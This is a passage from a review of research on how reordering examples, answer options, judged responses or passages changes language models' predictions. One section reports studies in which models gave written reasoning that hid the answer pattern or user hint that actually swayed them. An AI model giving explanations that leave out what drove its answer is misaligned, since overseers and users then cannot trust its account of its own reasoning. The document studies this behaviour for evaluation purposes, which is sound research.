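For labelled examples, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) applies the same condition to the probability of the labels given the inputs, moving each input together with its label. Conversely, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any learner whose predictions are exchangeable predicts exactly as some Bayesian with independent observations would.

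Suppose a learner sees three tosses of a coin whose bias it doesn't know, and its prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. The probability that the next toss lands heads is then

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of tosses).

After two heads and one tail, this is 3/5, or 0.6, whatever the order. The table compares this learner with two others. One gives each toss half the weight of the toss after it, so the latest toss counts 1, the one before it 1/2 and the first 1/4. After HHT, the heads have a combined weight of 3/4 and all three tosses have a combined weight of 7/4. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.43. The other commits the gambler's fallacy, expecting tails to be more likely after a run of heads. It uses the Bayesian formula but counts tails in place of heads.

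| Order of tosses | Bayesian with uniform prior | Halves the weight of older tosses | Gambler's fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| HTH | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| THH | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

An order probe detects the halving learner but not the gambler, whose prediction is the same in every row. The gambler's predictions still aren't exchangeable. Before any tosses, it gives HHT a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8 and HTH a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probe misses this because it usually checks only the last prediction, while exchangeability constrains the prediction at every step. Passing the probe is therefore necessary for this kind of Bayesian learning but not sufficient.

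A learner can also pass while changing its predictions by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 coin tosses, one at a time, and compared the models' predictions with the formula above. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Samanta and colleagues didn't reorder the tosses, but a model could make either error equally in every order and still pass.

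### Predicting after imagined data

Falck and colleagues tested a different consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property. Roughly, it means that a learner can't learn anything by imagining more data. If the learner gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads, it must also give a 60% chance to the toss after that, and to every later one, once it averages over everything that might happen in between. In symbols, for every k ≥ 1,

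p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ).

After a single head, the Bayesian in the example predicts heads with probability 2/3. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 3/4, and if it is tails, it falls to 1/2. The average, weighted by the probability of each toss, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the current prediction. The gambler predicts heads with probability 1/3 after the same head, but its average is 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/12, so it fails this test although it passed the order probe.

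Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why the martingale property matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model violates the property, the predicted result for a patient can depend on whether the company simulates that patient 51st or 100th, although the order has no medical meaning.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, two sizes of GPT-3 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a sequence of observations, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether their statistics fell within the range expected of a Bayesian learner. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when the continuations were 25 tosses long, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common with continuations of 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except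 GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The researchers conclude that these models' learning from examples is not Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. Falck and colleagues note that a model that usually follows the Bayesian rule may still depart from it occasionally, and that long continuations give it more chances to do so. If the probability of a departure is 1% at each toss, the probability of at least one is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100.

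Some learners also pass the martingale test even though reordering their examples would show that order matters. After HHT, the halving learner predicts heads with probability 3/7. Adding an imagined toss changes that prediction to 11/15 after heads or 1/5 after tails. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities for the toss, the average is 3/7 × 11/15 + 4/7 × 1/5 = 3/7, so the learner passes exactly, although its predictions depend heavily on order. The results of Falck and colleagues therefore don't show how much a model's predictions change when someone reorders its examples.

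They also ran a check that could detect such a learner. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin should shrink at a known rate as tosses accumulate, but the halving learner forgets old tosses, so its uncertainty stays high. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the expected rate.

### What an order effect costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data. But they argue that a model can fail such a test and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian would. They measure the difference as the model's average extra log loss compared with the Bayesian prediction. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened.

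They prove that this cost has two parts:

average cost of using one order = cost of the prediction averaged over orders + extra cost of using only one order.

The extra loss from relying on a single order is never negative, and it is zero if order has no effect. In the coin example, the halving learner's three predictions have an average loss 0.138 bits higher than that of the Bayesian prediction of 0.6. The average of the three predictions is 0.67, and its loss is only 0.014 bits higher. The other 0.124 bits come from relying on a single order.

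The main tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 coin tosses, the smaller model's loss exceeded the Bayesian learner's by 0.020 bits per prediction, and the larger model's by 0.011. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These gaps are small, but after so many tosses, a learner that simply predicts the share of heads so far would also be very close to the Bayesian, as Chlon and colleagues acknowledge.

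They therefore also tested shorter sequences and compared the models with this simple rule. After four tosses, the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the rule. But for this comparison they averaged the model's predictions over different orders, which removes the order effect in dispute. The result is evidence about the average prediction, as the words "in expectation" in their title suggest, whereas a user who sends one prompt gets a prediction for only one order.

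A low cost also does not rule out noticeable order effects. Chlon and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the probabilities a model gives under two random orders is at most twice the cost, measured with natural logarithms. For a cost of 0.020 bits, the probabilities under two orders could typically differ by up to 17 percentage points, though the actual differences may be much smaller.

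They found that order made little practical difference on MMLU. They gave Qwen2.5-7B eight worked examples in 16 random orders for each of 1,200 questions. Averaging its predictions over the orders raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%. The averaged predictions got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order. Jayasekera and colleagues use the same kind of averaging to bring a model's predictions closer to exchangeability, but it can't fix every failure. The gambler, for example, would give the same wrong prediction before and after averaging.

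The two studies are compatible. Falck and colleagues show that several models aren't exactly Bayesian, and Chlon and colleagues show that some newer models come close on simple data after many observations. The second result doesn't make it safe to use a model as in the drug trial, where each simulated patient becomes evidence for the next one and small errors can build up. Chlon and colleagues scored one prediction at a time.

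### Learners that expect change

Even a perfect Bayesian can be sensitive to order. If the coin's bias might drift over time, recent tosses are better evidence about the next one, and a Bayesian should give them more weight. An order effect therefore refutes only the combined claim that the model is Bayesian and treats its examples as exchangeable. Models are trained on ordinary text, where order usually carries information, so it may be reasonable for them not to treat examples as exchangeable.

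Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied how models respond when the bias does change. They gave eight models a sequence of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. They then found the decay factor that best matched each model's predictions. A factor of 1 means that old tosses keep their full weight, and a factor of 0.5 halves their weight with each new toss. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, and Google's Gemma 2 2B, at 0.49, was almost exactly a halving learner. (Their rule also discounts the prior, so with a factor of 0.5 and a uniform prior it gives 0.44 for HHT and 0.81 for THH, slightly less extreme than the values in the table.)

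Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but many of the discounts are large. With a factor of 0.49, a toss has only 3% of its weight left after five more tosses. A single change in 100 tosses wouldn't justify discounting that quickly. With a factor of 0.91, a model in effect uses about the last 11 tosses, which is easier to justify. Gupta and colleagues also fitted the factors only to sequences in which the bias changed, so a model might discount less when the bias stays constant.

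To distinguish an expectation of change from a failure to learn properly, an investigator could compare the order effects after telling the model that the same coin produced every toss and after telling it that someone may have swapped the coin. This comparison works only if the model uses such statements. When Gupta and colleagues told models how often a coin lands heads, those without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% regardless of the figure.

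An expectation of change should also make later examples count for more. The results of Lu and colleagues don't fit this pattern well. If all the models had simply given more weight to recent examples, similar orders should have helped or harmed each of them, but the best sequence of positive and negative labels varied unpredictably with model size.

### Tasks where order should matter

As with the moved phrases, a stable prediction is more informative if the same model changes its predictions when order does matter. Chlon and colleagues included such a control when they changed the position numbers used in Qwen2.5-7B's positional encoding. They restarted the numbering at every example, so the numbers no longer indicated which example came first. On a task where order was irrelevant, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21, while log loss rose only from 0.62 to 0.64. On a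 control task where the first example had a special role, and the model therefore needed this position information, log loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

They also trained small transformers with and without positional encodings, and the order effect vanished in those without. They conclude that order effects come from the encoding and not from the transformer architecture. That conclusion is too broad. Without an encoding, these networks combined information from all positions in a way that ignores order, but in ordinary language models the causal mask can also carry information about order, as Zuo and colleagues showed.

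In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) apply the same idea to models of people. They trained 14 language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict the choices of participants in 160 psychology experiments. For two experiments, they shuffled each participant's earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the prediction for a later trial varied.

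In one experiment, 768 participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The experimenters had chosen each trio independently and gave no feedback, so the order of earlier trials should not matter. In the other, 1,295 participants chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. Oh and Gobet argue that order should matter here, because shuffling produces a series of offers that the procedure could never have generated. As they expected, shuffling barely changed the trained models' predictions in the odd-one-out task but did affect them in the payment task.

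The predictions may also have been stable because the models judged each trio of objects on its own and made little use of earlier trials. Replacing a participant's earlier trials with somebody else's would test this. If the predictions still didn't change, their stability under shuffling would not be evidence for or against exchangeability.

The control has a problem too. Suppose each participant has a fixed degree of patience and judges every offer separately. A Bayesian who sees all the offers and answers would learn the same amount about that patience whatever their order, even though earlier answers determined which offers came next. Order would matter only if people's choices also depended on what they had just seen or chosen, which is plausible but needs separate evidence. With only one experiment of each kind, the contrast might also come from other differences between the tasks.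 A cleaner control would use the same task twice, once with a fixed rule and once with a rule that changes partway through, so the most recent examples would determine the right answer only in the second version.

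## Reordered answer options: content, position or letter

An investigator can also reorder the options of a multiple-choice question. With a few exceptions, such as "both A and B", their order affects neither the question's meaning nor the correct answer. If a model's answer still changes when the options move, and chance isn't the reason, the likely explanations are position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list, and label bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its letter or number.

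### One question in four orders

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. They showed the options in four cyclic shifts. Each shift moves the last option to the top and the others down one place, so every option appears once in every place. The table shows the answers that three simple rules would give.

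| Options as listed | Follow the content | Take the first option | Take letter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heat, B light, C solar, D electrical | Heat | Heat | Heat |
| A electrical, B heat, C light, D solar | Heat | Electrical | Electrical |
| A solar, B electrical, C heat, D light | Heat | Solar | Solar |
| A light, B solar, C electrical, D heat | Heat | Light | Light |

Phi-3-mini answered A in all four orders, so it was right once and wrong three times. Its probabilities still depended on the content. In the three orders it got wrong, "heat" had 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability on the four letters, and the option at A had almost all the rest. A preference for A put the first option ahead of the right answer by a small margin. If each option's probabilities were averaged over the four orders, "heat" would have the highest average.

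The last two columns of the table are identical because A is always the first option. To tell the first-place rule from the letter rule, an investigator has to vary letters and places independently. If the list were "B electrical, A solar, C heat, D light", the content rule would give heat, the first-place rule would give electrical, and the letter rule would give solar.

### Evidence for letters and for places

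Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied 20 models. They first moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. A model that chose answers only by their content would have the same accuracy in every column of this table.

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
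| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |

The models favor different answer options. LLaMA 30B scored 14 points lower than GPT-3.5-turbo on the original questions but scored higher when every correct answer was at A.

To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, and measured bias as the standard deviation of the four figures. They then changed the labels. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

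| Labels | Bias, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Bias, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Same letters, random order | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

When the letters are in random order, B can appear anywhere in the list, so a preference for a position can't produce a preference for B. Randomizing the letters hardly changed the bias between them. Removing the labels left only the positions, and the bias nearly disappeared. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the letters.

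Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, which could account for some of the improvement. Without letters, GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and the researchers scored the open models on the probability of each option's text. Considerable bias still remained in LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B, and bias increased slightly on MMLU and ARC in two of the larger Llama 2 models.

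Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, reached the opposite conclusion with newer models and questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov hid the question and showed only the four options. On 400 of these items, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option regardless of its label. A model with no preference would choose each position about 25% of the time.

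| Labels | First option chosen | Last option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Numbers | 9.0% | 31.0% |

Changing the labels barely affected the bias toward the first position but did change the bias toward the last. Ovcharov describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second".

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ovcharov's new labels stayed in their usual order, so a model that avoids the first label of any series would behave like one that avoids the first position. Zheng and colleagues tried similar replacements, and the bias on MMLU stayed between 3.8 and 8.1. They list this among the results that support label bias, while Ovcharov takes a similar result as evidence of position bias. Replacing the labels in order can't distinguish between the two biases, and only Zheng and colleagues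 also put the labels in random order, which can.

Hiding the question may also matter, because a model with less information may have different preferences than it does when it can read the question. The models themselves may differ too. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined the internal states of two small models at the option letters. Reassigning the letters substantially changed the arrangement of these states in Qwen3-8B, while in Llama 3.2 3B the arrangement depended more on the order of the list.

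Position alone can change a model's answer. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a model that scores each option directly, without using letters. Reordering the options changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions, and on 7.2% after further training with shuffled options. Another version, trained on the same material, in which the options shared position numbers and could not attend to one another, changed only 0.5% of its answers. Laya doesn't generate text, however, so these results don't show how much position contributes to changed answers in ordinary language models.

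### Does the content matter at all?

A model can have a strong position bias and still use the content of the options. Ovcharov tests for this by placing the correct answer first, second, third and fourth in turn. If a model ignores content and chooses the first position 10% of the time, it will be right 10% of the time when the correct answer is there. The same holds for the other positions. Because the rates of choosing each position add up to 100%, the four accuracies of such a model must too, however strongly it prefers one position. If a model's accuracies add up to more than 100%, the excess comes from its use of content.

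| Model (question hidden) | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 52.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 8.5 points |

Sonnet had the largest position bias but still used the content, while Nova Pro's result is compatible with guessing. GPT-5.6 had little position bias and got half the items right without seeing the question, so stability under reordering doesn't show that a model used the question. Ovcharov suggests that wrong options in this examination often don't read like real law. In one, a child may carry out "various" everyday transactions instead of "minor" ones.

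### PriDe: estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also propose a correction called PriDe. It assumes that a model's probability for a letter is the product of two parts:

P_observed(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P_content(option at that letter).

The prior is the model's preference for a letter regardless of which option it labels, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. To estimate the prior for a question, PriDe calculates the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across all cyclic shifts. Each option appears under each letter once, so the content contributes the same factor to every letter's mean, and any difference between the means comes from the prior.

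Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. The model rates Y twice as likely as X to be correct, but it also favors the letter A by three to one.

| Letter | Probability when A is X and B is Y | Probability when A is Y and B is X | Geometric mean | Estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The model chooses A both times, so its answer flips from X to Y. Dividing the first pair of probabilities by the prior gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for X and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for Y. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become one-third for X and two-thirds for Y. The same calculation on the second pair also gives Y two-thirds, so the corrected answer is Y in both orders.

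Running every question in every order would take a lot of compute. PriDe runs only a small share of the questions, such as 5%, in every order, averages their priors and applies the average to the rest, which then need only one run each. This works to the extent that the preference is the same from question to question.

PriDe doesn't show whether the bias comes from the options' letters or their positions. Its cyclic shifts always keep the letter A first, so the estimated prior combines both preferences. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the correction doesn't need to separate them.

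### How often answers change and where they land

A bias score can hide the difference between a model that often changes its answer and a model that rarely does but nearly always moves towards the same letter. Ok and colleagues show how to separate the two. If a model sticks to one option through all the cyclic shifts, its answers fall once on each letter. Only the questions with a flip can make the totals uneven. The standard deviation of the four letters' shares of all answers is therefore exactly

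flip rate × skew,

where the flip rate counts a question if its answer changes in any of the orders, and the skew is the same standard deviation calculated only for the questions that flipped. Two invented models show how different behaviour can produce the same score.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Answers on flipped questions at A, B, C, D | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% |
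| Skew | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Combined score | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ok and colleagues measured both parts for 41 open models on up to 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Some of this is arithmetic, because every flipped question produces at least one wrong answer. With four options and 90% accuracy, at most 40% of questions can flip. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was too low to limit the flip rate.

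Flips were concentrated on questions where the model was uncertain. When a question whose answer flipped was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the pattern wasn't only due to uncertain answers often being wrong.

Skew had a much weaker correlation with accuracy, at −0.33. The skew followed the letter preferences that PriDe estimated from a separate 5% of the questions. Because letters and positions moved together in these tests, the skew, like the prior, may reflect either.

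In another experiment, adding noise to a model's weights made its answers change more often when the options were reordered, but did not always strengthen its preference for particular positions. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and compared pairs of option orders. The original model's answers differed in 42% of pairs, and two separate draws of noise raised this to 58% and 66%. The researchers measured position preference as the share of answers that would have to move to make the four positions equally common. This share was 15% in the original model, and 15% and 37% in the two weakened models.

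The distinction also matters for corrections. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question twice, with the options in a given order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option and picks the option with the largest product. In the table, the accuracy range shows how much accuracy depends on which letter holds the correct answers. Rank reversals are pairs of models that swap ranks when the options move.

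| Method | Accuracy range | Rank reversals | Change in accuracy | Change in share always wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |

PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, because it removes an average preference but doesn't connect a model's answer in one order with its answer in another. Combining the two orders eliminated about a third of the flips, but the model then chose the same wrong option more often, and this increase was larger than the gain in accuracy.

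Reversal also can't remove every preference. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C, so a steady decline in preference from A to D cancels out. A preference for the outer options over the inner ones remains, because each outer option only moves to the other outer position.

Ok and colleagues assumed that the open models would always give the same answer to the same prompt. For three OpenAI models whose answers can vary between runs, they measured a baseline from repeated runs on 535 MMLU questions. The first two columns compare two runs, and the flip rate covers four.

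| Model | Different answer, same order | Different answer, new order | Flip rate over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Only GPT-6-Luna clearly changed its answer more often after reordering than after a simple repetition. Its flip rate after reordering was 34.2%, only about four points higher than after repetition. Without that baseline, the 34.2% would look like a large order effect.

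### How much comes from the scoring?

Many of these studies take the model's answer to be whichever letter from A to D has the highest probability as the next token, without looking at what it writes. This can misidentify the answer if the model would have started its reply with something else. Gemma 7B, for example, usually starts with "Answer:", so the letter probabilities at that point may have little to do with the letter it goes on to write.

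Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested both methods while shuffling the options of MMLU questions. They trained another model to identify the chosen option in the written reply. To measure how much the answers varied, they used entropy, which is 0 if a model always chooses the same option and 1 if it divides its choices equally between two.

| Model | Letter and written answer disagree | Entropy, letter probabilities | Entropy, written answers |
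|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For the last three models, entropy was about 35% lower when the researchers scored the written answers. Scoring therefore exaggerated the order effect considerably, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. The scoring method made no difference for Mistral, which usually followed the instruction to reply with a single letter.

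Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue more broadly that rigid scoring has exaggerated prompt sensitivity. They rewrote the instructions and formats of six benchmarks in 12 ways and tested seven models. For the multiple-choice questions, they compared scoring by letter probabilities with scoring by another language model, which checked whether the written reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, switching from letter probabilities to the model's scoring reduced the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 versions from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

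They didn't test option order, so the result is only indirect evidence about it. Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. When people marked Gemma 2's replies to 50 of these questions, correctness varied across the 12 versions on 14% of them. It varied on 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

### Judging two answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to choose the better of two responses. Swapping the responses is an order probe with two options, and a judge that chooses by content should prefer the same response in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, each made up of a response X and a response Y, in both orders.

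| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X both times | 35 |
| Y both times | 35 |
| Whichever came first, both times | 24 |
| Whichever came second, both times | 6 |

Swapping the order of the responses changes which one the judge prefers in 30% of pairs, and 80% of the verdicts on those pairs favour the first response. Over all 200 verdicts, the first response wins 59% of the time, which makes the bias seem modest despite the frequent flips.

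Swapping the order of two responses can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the label if the first response is always called "Assistant 1". Zheng and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier finding that GPT-4 favoured the response with that name. An investigator could separate the two effects by sometimes putting "Assistant 2" first.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 model judges on 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 comparisons. They concluded that the order effects weren't due to chance and varied considerably between judges and tasks. The effects depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two responses and weakly on length. The influence of the quality gap fits Ok and colleagues' finding that flips occur mostly where two options are close.

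Reporting only how often a judge flips could miss much of the difference between judges. On two ordinary benchmarks with two options per question, Ok and colleagues found that skew accounted for 62% of the variation in the combined score on a logarithmic scale, and flip rate for 22%. With four options, skew accounted for 23% and flip rate for 45%. These benchmark questions have correct answers, so the proportions may differ when a model judges quality.

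A common precaution is to accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. This removes the pairs on which order decided the outcome, but a judge can still be wrong in both orders, for instance if it always prefers the longer response.

### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

A multiple-choice question requires a model to find the right option and then produce the matching letter. Wong and colleagues tested whether these are separate steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the winning option from a model's internal states at different points in the prompt, from the line break after the last option to the final token before the answer.

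At first, the winning option's letter always matched its position. Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters without moving the options and tested the same probes again. Just after the last option, the probes still identified the winning option's position but no longer its letter, while close to the answer the reverse was true. This suggests that the models first choose an option by its content and later bind it to the letter they produce.

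A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's states, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Wong and colleagues used activation patching, copying the relevant part of the states from one version of a question into another with different letters or contents. Patching had almost no effect just after the options but a strong effect at the last token before the answer. The later signal therefore controls the letter, but the experiment doesn't show that the earlier one controls the choice.

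Another of their patching experiments complicates this account, because it suggests that letters play some part even while the model is processing the options. They copied only the signal that indicated whether an option was correct, taking it from the line break after each option. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the original answer's score is fully restored, the effect in Llama was 0.75 to 0.87 when they matched the options by letter, but zero or negative when they matched them by content. In Qwen, it was 0.38 to 0.45 by letter and close to zero by content.

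If the two-step account is broadly right, order effects have two possible sources. The order of the options could affect which one the model chooses, because the causal mask makes it process the first option without access to the others. (Similarly, if the options come before a passage they depend on, the model processes them without access to the passage.) Or the model could choose the same option every time but produce the wrong letter, because it favours A or fails to connect the option with its label.

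Removing the letters should eliminate errors in producing the letter but not errors in choosing the answer. If so, most of GPT-3.5-turbo's bias arose when it produced the letter, while Laya's flips must have arisen when it chose the answer, because it has no letters to produce. Wong and colleagues didn't measure position bias, so this link between their results and order effects is an inference.

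### Worked examples in which the answer is always A

Worked examples can also give a model a preference for a letter. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA 30B tended to avoid C when the prompt contained no examples but favoured it when the prompt contained five.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) created such a preference on purpose. They tested GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Each prompt contained worked examples with a chain of thought. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always A, while in the other the correct letter varied. Both versions ended with the same new question.

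Both versions of the examples used the same questions and options, but in one the correct answer was always A. If a model answered correctly after the varied examples but wrongly chose A after the others, the pattern had probably influenced it. The researchers could then check whether its written reasoning mentioned the pattern. An ordinary order probe shows that order affected an answer, but this one also tests the model's account of how it reached that answer.

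The pattern lowered accuracy, and the models wrote explanations that supported their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Turpin and colleagues tested a second cue, in which the user suggested an answer, and it caused the largest drop in accuracy, 36 points. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed one of the cues, only one mentioned the cue.

A is both a letter and the first position, so the models could have learned either pattern. The explanations mentioned neither, so the conclusion holds either way. The problem is that someone who reads an explanation would think the answer came from the content of the question. Following the pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person might also suspect that the next answer is A. The result also doesn't show that the models concealed anything, because they may have had no way of detecting what had influenced them.

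Later studies tested whether reasoning models more often disclose what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as a professor's opinion about the answer. When a cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Researchers at Anthropic used different hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

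These rates may not apply to reordered options. A model can quote a professor's opinion from the prompt, but no sentence in the prompt states that the answer is always A. The model would have to detect that pattern by comparing the examples before it could mention it.

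## Context placed before or after the question

A reading test for a language model often consists of a passage, a question about it and a list of answer options. An investigator can reorder these three blocks without changing the text inside them or the correct answer.

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, compared putting the passage before and after the question, without answer options, on nine models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Average accuracy was 49.90% with the passage first and 36.44% with the question first. Accuracy was higher with the passage first in all but two cases, where the difference was about a point. They did not explain why the order affected accuracy.

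In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) looked for the cause. They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four-option multiple-choice questions. They put the passage either before the question and options or after them. Both prompts ended by asking for a letter from A to D, and they took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

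| Dataset | Passage first | Passage last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service examination) | 39.08% | 32.94% | 6.1 points |
| SciQ (school science) | 94.16% | 86.89% | 7.3 points |
| RACE-M (middle school English examinations) | 74.32% | 49.57% | 24.8 points |
| RACE-H (high school English examinations) | 69.48% | 48.76% | 20.7 points |
| Average | 69.26% | 54.54% | 14.7 points |

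All 21 models did worse on average with the passage last, by between 10.0 and 18.6 points. There is no repeated-run baseline, but random variation would not lower all 21 models' scores on more than 6,500 questions.

Accuracy falls most on the two datasets with the longest passages, and Ok and Lee conclude that length makes the problem worse. But the datasets also differ in how much accuracy a model can lose. On LogiQA, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even in the better order. On SciQ, models often don't need the passage, since a commercial Google model that Ok and Lee also tested answered 92.7% of the questions correctly without it.

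### Unfamiliar format or forgotten options

One possible explanation is that models have mostly seen passages before questions in training and handle the other order badly. If so, instruction-tuned models should have a larger gap than base models, because their extra training contains many prompts in the usual format. Ok and Lee compared nine pairs of models and found almost the same gap in both groups, 14.70 points for base models and 14.12 for instruction-tuned ones.

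Worked examples in the passage-last order should also make the format more familiar. Five examples raised average accuracy in that order from 54.5% to 57.6%, still far below the 69.3% that the models reached with the passage first and no examples. The largest gain was 11 points, for the small Qwen3-0.6B.

These results weaken the explanation but do not rule it out. The first comparison can only detect a habit that models acquire during instruction tuning. Base models learn from text that includes textbooks and exams, where a passage normally comes before the questions, so they may already have the habit. Five examples may also be too few to undo it.

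Another possibility is that the model can't retrieve the options when a long passage follows them. Earlier research had found that models often fail to use information in the middle of a long prompt. Ok and Lee therefore asked models to repeat each option word for word after processing the whole prompt. The models did so 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first, so they could still retrieve the options.

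The model is unlikely to be neglecting the options when the passage comes last, because the researchers also measured attention to the options and found that it rose through the layers instead of falling. The model's ability to repeat an option on request is weaker evidence, since it may still ignore that option when choosing an answer.

### What the causal mask hides

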